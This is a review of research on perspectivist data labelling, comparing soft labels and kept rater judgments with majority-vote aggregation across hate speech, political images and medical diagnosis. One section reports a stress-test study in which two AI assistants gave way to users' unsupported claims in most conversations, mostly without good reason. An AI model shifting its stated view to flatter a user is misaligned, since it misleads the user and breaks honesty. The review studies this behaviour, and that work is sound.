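In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from soft labels. They trained two language models on four tasks: detecting hate speech, abuse and irony, and identifying the stance of news articles. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, soft labels raised one model's macro-F1 from 48.6 to 72.3. This score weights hateful and harmless posts equally as classes, although only about 9% of the posts were hateful.

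The comparison makes soft labels look better than they are, because the majority-label baseline had failed. A classifier that called every post harmless would score about 48, so the baseline had learned almost nothing about hateful posts. On the abuse dataset, where raters agreed more, the same model had a higher macro-F1 with majority labels than with soft labels.

Macro-F1 also measures agreement with the majority. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with the raters' split, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is closer. On the Gab posts, soft labels reduced the divergence from 0.388 to 0.052, and it fell on the other three tasks too. This is a gain for minorities in the sense of raters who are outvoted on an item, because the model estimates their share better. The result doesn't show that the model can predict any particular rater's judgments.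 The researchers also excluded items without a majority label, which removed some of the most divided cases.

Two related studies changed the prompts rather than the models' training. One of them, *Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested four language models on datasets in English, Arabic and Italian. Asking the models to consider several perspectives improved their predictions of merged labels in English, which is again a gain in an average score. In Arabic and Italian, asking for a distribution over the labels brought the answers closer to the human judgments.

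*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier English-only study by the same five researchers, shows how such requests can fail. The researchers asked four small open models, now several generations old, to supply one label per rater. The models tended to repeat uniform patterns, such as giving every rater the same label. When asked for percentages, they tended to give 90/10 and 80/20 splits. They matched the human distribution better when they gave a single label and the researchers used the underlying probabilities.

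### Demographic traits as stand-ins for viewpoints

If individual dissenters are hard to predict, developers might try to represent groups instead. Sirotkina's study suggests that a single demographic trait is a poor guide to what people think. The study used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, Sirotkina trained a classifier to predict from an image alone whether the two groups would rate it differently, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

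The classifier reached 69% when comparing Democrats with Republicans and 79% when comparing liberals with conservatives, but only 50% to 58% when comparing demographic groups. These figures are for whichever outcome was harder to predict. Comparing Democratic women with Republican women gave 82%. A developer who recruited more women without considering their politics could therefore get very different judgments depending on which women took part.

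One reason is that differences between demographic groups change direction depending on the subject. Women rated 76% of the gun images more favourably than men did, while men rated 78% of the LGBTQ+ images more favourably than women did. A model that learned one overall "female perspective" would average out these differences.

Another reason is statistical noise. Sirotkina divided each group's raters at random and calculated the gap between the groups twice. The two results had a correlation of 0.74 for party but only 0.20 for gender, so some of the failure may come from having too few raters per image. A second model, which used individual ratings and took people's other traits into account, reached 69% for age and 62% for gender but found nothing for income. Demographic traits carry some information, but far less than political identity for these images. The results concern averages for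 American groups and do not show how well the method predicts any one person.

Xu and Jurgens warn of the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of that person's group. Ali and colleagues found that raters within each demographic group disagreed widely about toxicity, which illustrates the danger. *Voices in a Crowd* first groups raters by how they label and only then checks their backgrounds. Some of the resulting clusters combined traits, such as one of right-leaning, highly educated raters in a dataset where most people were neither. Group membership can still matter when it brings relevant experience. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which community insiders and academics interpreted gang-related language differently.

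### People whom nobody asked

All these methods start from the judgments that developers collected. If nobody from a certain community rated the data, the dataset would be the same whether people in that community agreed with the raters about everything or about nothing. Their views therefore can't affect a model trained on that data, whether the developer merges the labels or keeps every one.

Weighting can correct for a group's underrepresentation only if the pool includes some raters from that group. If a group makes up 20% of the population and 5% of the raters, a developer can count each of its judgments four times. In a pool of 100 raters, five people would then represent a fifth of the population. The algorithms in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* also needed at least one training rating from every person whose answers they predicted, so the finding that people who gave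 few ratings fared no worse doesn't extend to people who gave none.

Small panels cause a milder version of the problem. If 10% of people hold a view and developers choose three raters at random for each item, about 73% of items will have no rater who holds it (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). With the 12 raters that Cabitza and colleagues recommend for questions with two possible answers, the figure falls to 28%. A model that predicts each rater's judgments can fill some of these gaps, but only if people with that view labelled enough other items.

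Cabitza and colleagues also recommend testing models on data from other settings. They suggest that a drop in performance may mean the model fitted an unrepresentative sample, and that a perspectivist approach could reduce that risk. The approach would help with groups missing from the sample only if the developer also found new raters, because separating the original raters' labels doesn't add anyone.

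Muhumuza and colleagues propose recruiting raters from the communities that hateful posts target. They recognise that this would expose people to slurs and threats against themselves, and that it is unclear who may speak for a community. At a minimum, they want participation to be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support and clear warnings about the content.

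## When is aggregating judgments the better choice?

Some disagreements are only mistakes, and merging judgments is an easy way to remove them. Suppose an X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, and each rater is right 80% of the time. If three raters err independently, their majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. With five raters the figure is 94.2%, and with thirteen it is 99.3%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, merging makes the result less accurate. The majority is then right 35.2% of the time with three raters and 31.7% with five.

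Raters seldom err independently, because a difficult item misleads many of them. The thirteen radiologists whose knee readings Cabitza and colleagues discuss had a raw agreement of 82%. If they had all been equally accurate and had erred independently, each would have been right 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and their majority would have been wrong on about one in 10,000 images. In fact, the majority was wrong on 61 of 427 images. Adding raters who find the same items difficult does little to reduce such errors.

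### When no other rule beats a majority vote

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when a developer who wants one label per item cannot improve on the majority vote. Their benchmark is an ideal estimator that knows how often raters err and how common each class is, and picks the most probable label given the votes. In the simplest case there are two classes and an odd number of independent raters, who all mistake either class for the other at the same rate ρ, below one half. If ν is the share of items in one class, the majority vote matches the ideal estimator on every item exactly when

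ρ < ν < 1 − ρ

Each class's share of the items must therefore be larger than the error rate. At an error rate of 20%, a class that makes up 30% of the items meets this condition, but one that makes up 10% does not.

Whether the ideal estimator follows a narrow majority depends on how common abusive comments are. If two raters call a comment abusive, one disagrees, and each is right 80% of the time, two opposing votes cancel out and the remaining vote favours "abusive" by 4 to 1. When 30% of comments are abusive, the odds are 7 to 3 against "abusive" before the vote and 12 to 7 in favour after it. When 10% are abusive, the odds start at 9 to 1 against and are still 9 to 4 against after the vote, so the ideal estimator labels the comment not abusive despite the majority.

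The ideal estimator is best only in that it makes the fewest errors overall. With three raters and 10% abusive comments, it labels a comment abusive only if all three raters do. It is right on 94.4% of comments, compared with 89.6% for the majority vote, but it catches only 51.2% of the abusive ones, while the majority vote catches 89.6%. A moderator who worries more about missed abuse than false alarms might prefer the majority vote here, even though it fails the test.

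Purificato and colleagues extend the result to some cases of unequal reliability and to raters who err more on one class than the other. For raters who err more on one class, the condition also depends on the number of raters. Since nobody knows the true error rate in practice, they also show how to check the condition with high probability from estimates.

A perspectivist can reply that the theorem assumes a true label. If 30% of people find a joke insulting and 70% don't, the formula would count the 30% as errors even if everyone had read the joke carefully. Fleisig and colleagues argue that a task may lack a true label because its designers underspecified it, or because reasonable people who understand it still disagree. They also distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that rater belongs to the community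 a comment is about and knows more than the other raters, the average may be the prejudiced judgment.

### Training on every label or only on the majority's

The theorem compares the majority vote with other ways of choosing one label, but a model can also learn from all the raters' labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026; first released in 2022) compares the two approaches for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no questions. In their theory, *m* raters label each item, and the chance that a rater answers "yes" depends on a weighted sum of the item's features. All raters share the same weights, so they would draw the line between "yes" and "no" in the same place and differ only by chance or in reliability.

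The outcome depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning it correctly describes how the chance of a "yes" rises with the weighted sum. The table gives results for large samples with normally distributed features.

| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated dividing line, well-specified model | falls as 1/*m* | falls as 1/√*m* |
| Variance of the estimated dividing line, misspecified model | does not fall with *m* | falls as 1/√*m* |
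| Scale of the model's scores | stays roughly constant | grows as √*m* |

With 16 raters per item, and ignoring constants, a well-specified model's variance falls to a sixteenth if it uses every label and to a quarter if it uses only the majority label. If the model is misspecified, for instance because it treats careful and careless raters alike, the extra raters still help when it uses the majority label but no longer help when it uses every label. The majority label mostly shows which side of 50% an item falls on, and a model can learn that without fitting the exact shape of the curve.

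The last row shows the drawback of this robustness. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of saying "yes" to an item, their majority says "yes" 68% of the time, and a model trained on majorities learns to predict 68% instead of 60%. Adding more raters makes the model more overconfident.

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments on two real datasets and a large, partly synthetic one. In these experiments, models trained on majority labels had worse-calibrated probabilities and made more classification errors. The researchers want published datasets to include the separate labels, because a developer can merge them later but cannot recover them from the majority labels.

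The theory supports keeping raters' labels separate even if their viewpoints don't differ. It assumes that all raters share one dividing line and shows that their disagreement is useful even when it is pure noise. It does not cover groups of raters who draw the line in different places, the case perspectivists care about most.

### Campagner's studies of pooled judgments

Campagner has also worked on the benefits of aggregation. In *Unity Is Intelligence*, Ronzio, Campagner and colleagues (2021) asked medical students, recent graduates and residents to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Between 75 and 140 people read each of the ten ECGs and wrote their findings in their own words. The researchers then drew random groups of 3 to 30 readers and compared each group's most frequent answer with the reference diagnosis.

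On seven ECGs, groups were 31 to 61 percentage points more accurate than individual readers. Part of the gain comes from the scoring. An individual was marked correct only for giving the right answer and no other, while a group was marked correct if its most frequent answer was right. A reader who named both the right finding and a wrong one was therefore marked wrong individually but still added a correct vote to the group. This may explain much of the result on ECG 5, a difficult recording with several findings. Only 3.5% of individuals read it correctly, but accuracy rose almost linearly with group size.

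The groups generally did worse than individuals on the other three ECGs. Only about 10% of readers gave the correct answer for ECGs 7 and 10, and larger groups more reliably chose a popular wrong answer. The cardiology residents, whom the study treats as its experts, all read ECG 7 correctly, while the accuracy of groups without them fell towards 0%. Ronzio and colleagues suspect that the other readers hadn't seen this kind of ECG, since most had trained at the same institution. Still, non-expert groups outperformed the individual experts on six of the ten ECGs.

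The researchers also tried weighting the votes by confidence or experience. Weighting by confidence significantly beat the other rules in 8 of 20 comparisons, while weighting by experience helped in 2 and hurt in 3. They also tried reporting each group's five most frequent answers instead of one. By that looser standard, groups improved on individuals for all ten ECGs, and by 79 points on ECG 7. A shortlist still aggregates judgments, but it gives a doctor the chance to recognise a correct answer that only a minority gave.

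A larger study of pooled diagnoses, *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, used 1,333 cases that ten diagnosticians had each assessed independently. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, individual diagnosticians were right 46% of the time, and pooling all ten diagnosticians' judgments raised accuracy to 76%.

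Campagner has also compared aggregation rules using computer models as the voters. In *Ensemble learning, social choice and collective intelligence*, Campagner, Ciucci and Cabitza (2020) combined the predictions of many decision trees, simple models that classify an item through a series of tests. Three-way decision, which can leave an item undecided, and the "surprisingly popular" rule gave the best results. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more voters give than the voters expected, so a well-informed minority can win. Ronzio and colleagues suggest it for cases like ECG 7. The Borda and Copeland rules from voting theory did worse than bagging, a standard technique that trains models on random samples of the data and pools their predictions.

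The same three researchers then tested 21 methods on 40 datasets in *Aggregation models in ensemble learning* (2023). Bagging and methods from information fusion, a field that combines uncertain sources, outperformed those from social choice and collective intelligence. These comparisons are of little help in choosing a rule for combining people's judgments, because decision trees, unlike people, have no viewpoints to lose or claim to fair treatment.

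Campagner's objection to aggregation is therefore limited to the habit of counting votes and assuming that the outvoted raters were wrong. Campagner's 2023 paper with Cabitza and Basile accepts weak perspectivism, which ends in a single label, and suggests recruiting enough raters for the majority label to reach superhuman accuracy. It also proposes borrowing methods from social choice and, where a dataset is unreliable, merging judgments in ways that draw on professional expertise. ECG 7 is a good example of why the minority shouldn't be assumed wrong, but all ten ECGs have a correct answer, so the study gives no reason to merge judgments about whether a joke is insulting.

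### Telling a mistake from a viewpoint

A dataset that keeps every judgment also keeps mistakes, such as accidental clicks. Cabitza and colleagues list distinguishing errors from differences in viewpoint as an open problem, and they call for a theory of when this is possible. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, warn that few people will adopt it unless there are ways to control quality without discarding dissent.

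Developers can identify careless raters by planting control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them, looking at how quickly raters answer, or showing them the same item twice. None of these checks penalises a rater for disagreeing with the others. They work only if the developer has kept the individual answers. That is a reply to the objection, since a majority vote hides careless raters without identifying them.

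The checks are better at catching carelessness than honest misconceptions, because a student who gives the same wrong diagnosis twice looks just like someone with a settled opinion. Consistent disagreement can also have a cause other than error or opinion. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labellers in Venezuela whose supposed errors arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. A developer can discover this only by asking the raters.

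Clearer questions would remove some of the confusion. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. Raters were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the banned features. A dataset that mixed the two questions would contain disagreement caused by the wording rather than by differences between raters.

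### Sincere judgments that a model should not learn

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, raise a different problem, which is that a careful and sincere judgment may still be a bad thing to teach a model. They accept the part of the pluralist critique that says there is no single "humanity" to align AI with and that standard RLHF averages disagreement away. But they also reject aggregated preferences as a target, because a popular preference can still be harmful.

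In their scheme, a model should be as competent as it can be while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. No preference can override these requirements, so the model may not tell a comforting lie, even one that would help a patient keep to a treatment. Within these limits they welcome pluralism, both in conventions such as language and date formats and in real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation, where they favour Overton pluralism.

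Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys of people's beliefs. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Other figures are weaker evidence. For example, they list among majority-held values the view, shared by 68% of Europeans, that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but a person can agree that this is so and still detest it.

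Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that the floor is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that each part of it has a benchmark outside anyone's preferences. Accuracy is judged against the facts, competence by outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This argument works well for bribery but less well for physical punishment of children, which by their count is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate model would have to report that it harms children, but accuracy doesn't settle whether to condemn it. They concede that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, so the floor alone can't exclude every view they want to exclude.

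The objection doesn't favour majority labels either. If most raters hold a harmful view, a majority vote makes it the ground truth. Separate labels at least show who held it, and a developer can store a judgment without building a model that acts on it. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralists already allow for limits, and mainly want those limits to come first and to be public. Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivists rarely state how much disagreement they will accept. Raters might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and somebody has to decide which labels are reasonable for hate speech too.

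### Models that echo each user

When no single answer suits everyone, a developer may fit the model to each user. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that such a system can look pluralistic even though its users never encounter a view other than their own. Suppose that 60% of users favour a policy, 40% oppose it, and a chatbot agrees with each of them. Its answers match the split in the population exactly, but each user hears only their own opinion.

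To test how readily models give way, the researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim and then insists on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73.2% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's shifts and 11.2% of GPT-4o's were made for a good reason. The models gave way least often on claims that can be checked against evidence and most often on personal and professional matters.

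Both models are now several generations old, and the conversations were designed as a stress test, so they don't represent ordinary use. The coders also counted ambiguous changes as giving in, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. Most importantly, neither model had been trained on separate judgments or fitted to particular users. The experiment shows a weakness of ordinary assistants trained with RLHF, but researchers have yet to test whether perspectivist data would make it worse.

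Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to admit that their view is partial, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when there is a reason to. To point out a conflict, a model needs information about what other people think, which separate judgments can provide. Personalisation is also often harmless, as when a model explains the same science differently to a child and a graduate student.

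### Critics who do not defend the majority vote

Of these critics, Purificato and colleagues defend majority labels most directly, and Cheng and colleagues defend them for misspecified models. Kazeev and Phan do not defend them. Vishwarupe and colleagues call aggregation necessary, but by aggregation they mean Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, not reducing several labels to one.

*What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (Valette, 2024) criticizes perspectivism on different grounds. It compares annotation to a production line, where a project manager designs the task, a curator checks the output, and badly paid raters do repetitive work without seeing its purpose. Perspectivists object when a vote discards these workers' opinions, but keeping every label doesn't help people who have to read hateful posts all day, and the perspectivist manifesto mentions low pay only in a footnote.

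Valette's second complaint is that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. A rater may sincerely report their impression of a text but still misinterpret it, and that impression may depend on whether they were tired, worried or hungry. Some of the variation that perspectivists preserve could therefore result from bad working conditions. Cabitza and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking developers to report how long the labelling took and, in fields such as medicine and law, raters' working conditions. But reporting poor conditions doesn't improve them. The complaint applies equally to majority votes, which can also include labels from tired raters.

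Valette would replace much of this labelling with skilled analysis rather than defend aggregation. Researchers would assemble texts for a definite purpose, use software to find patterns in them and, where possible, rely on information that already comes with the texts, such as the star rating on a review. For hate speech, they might collect everything written by a habitual offender instead of asking strangers to grade single posts. This would require many fewer raters, but someone must still decide who counts as a habitual offender, and experts can disagree about that too.

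Fleisig and colleagues think the right procedure depends on the task. They describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone affected has a say, to "expert-driven" labelling, in which only some people do. For example, only people with medical training should label medical data, but all members of a community should help set its norms. Lived experience can also count as expertise. Developers often default to one point on this spectrum, an equal vote among whoever signed up. Fleisig and colleagues ask them to choose the point openly so that others can contest the choice.
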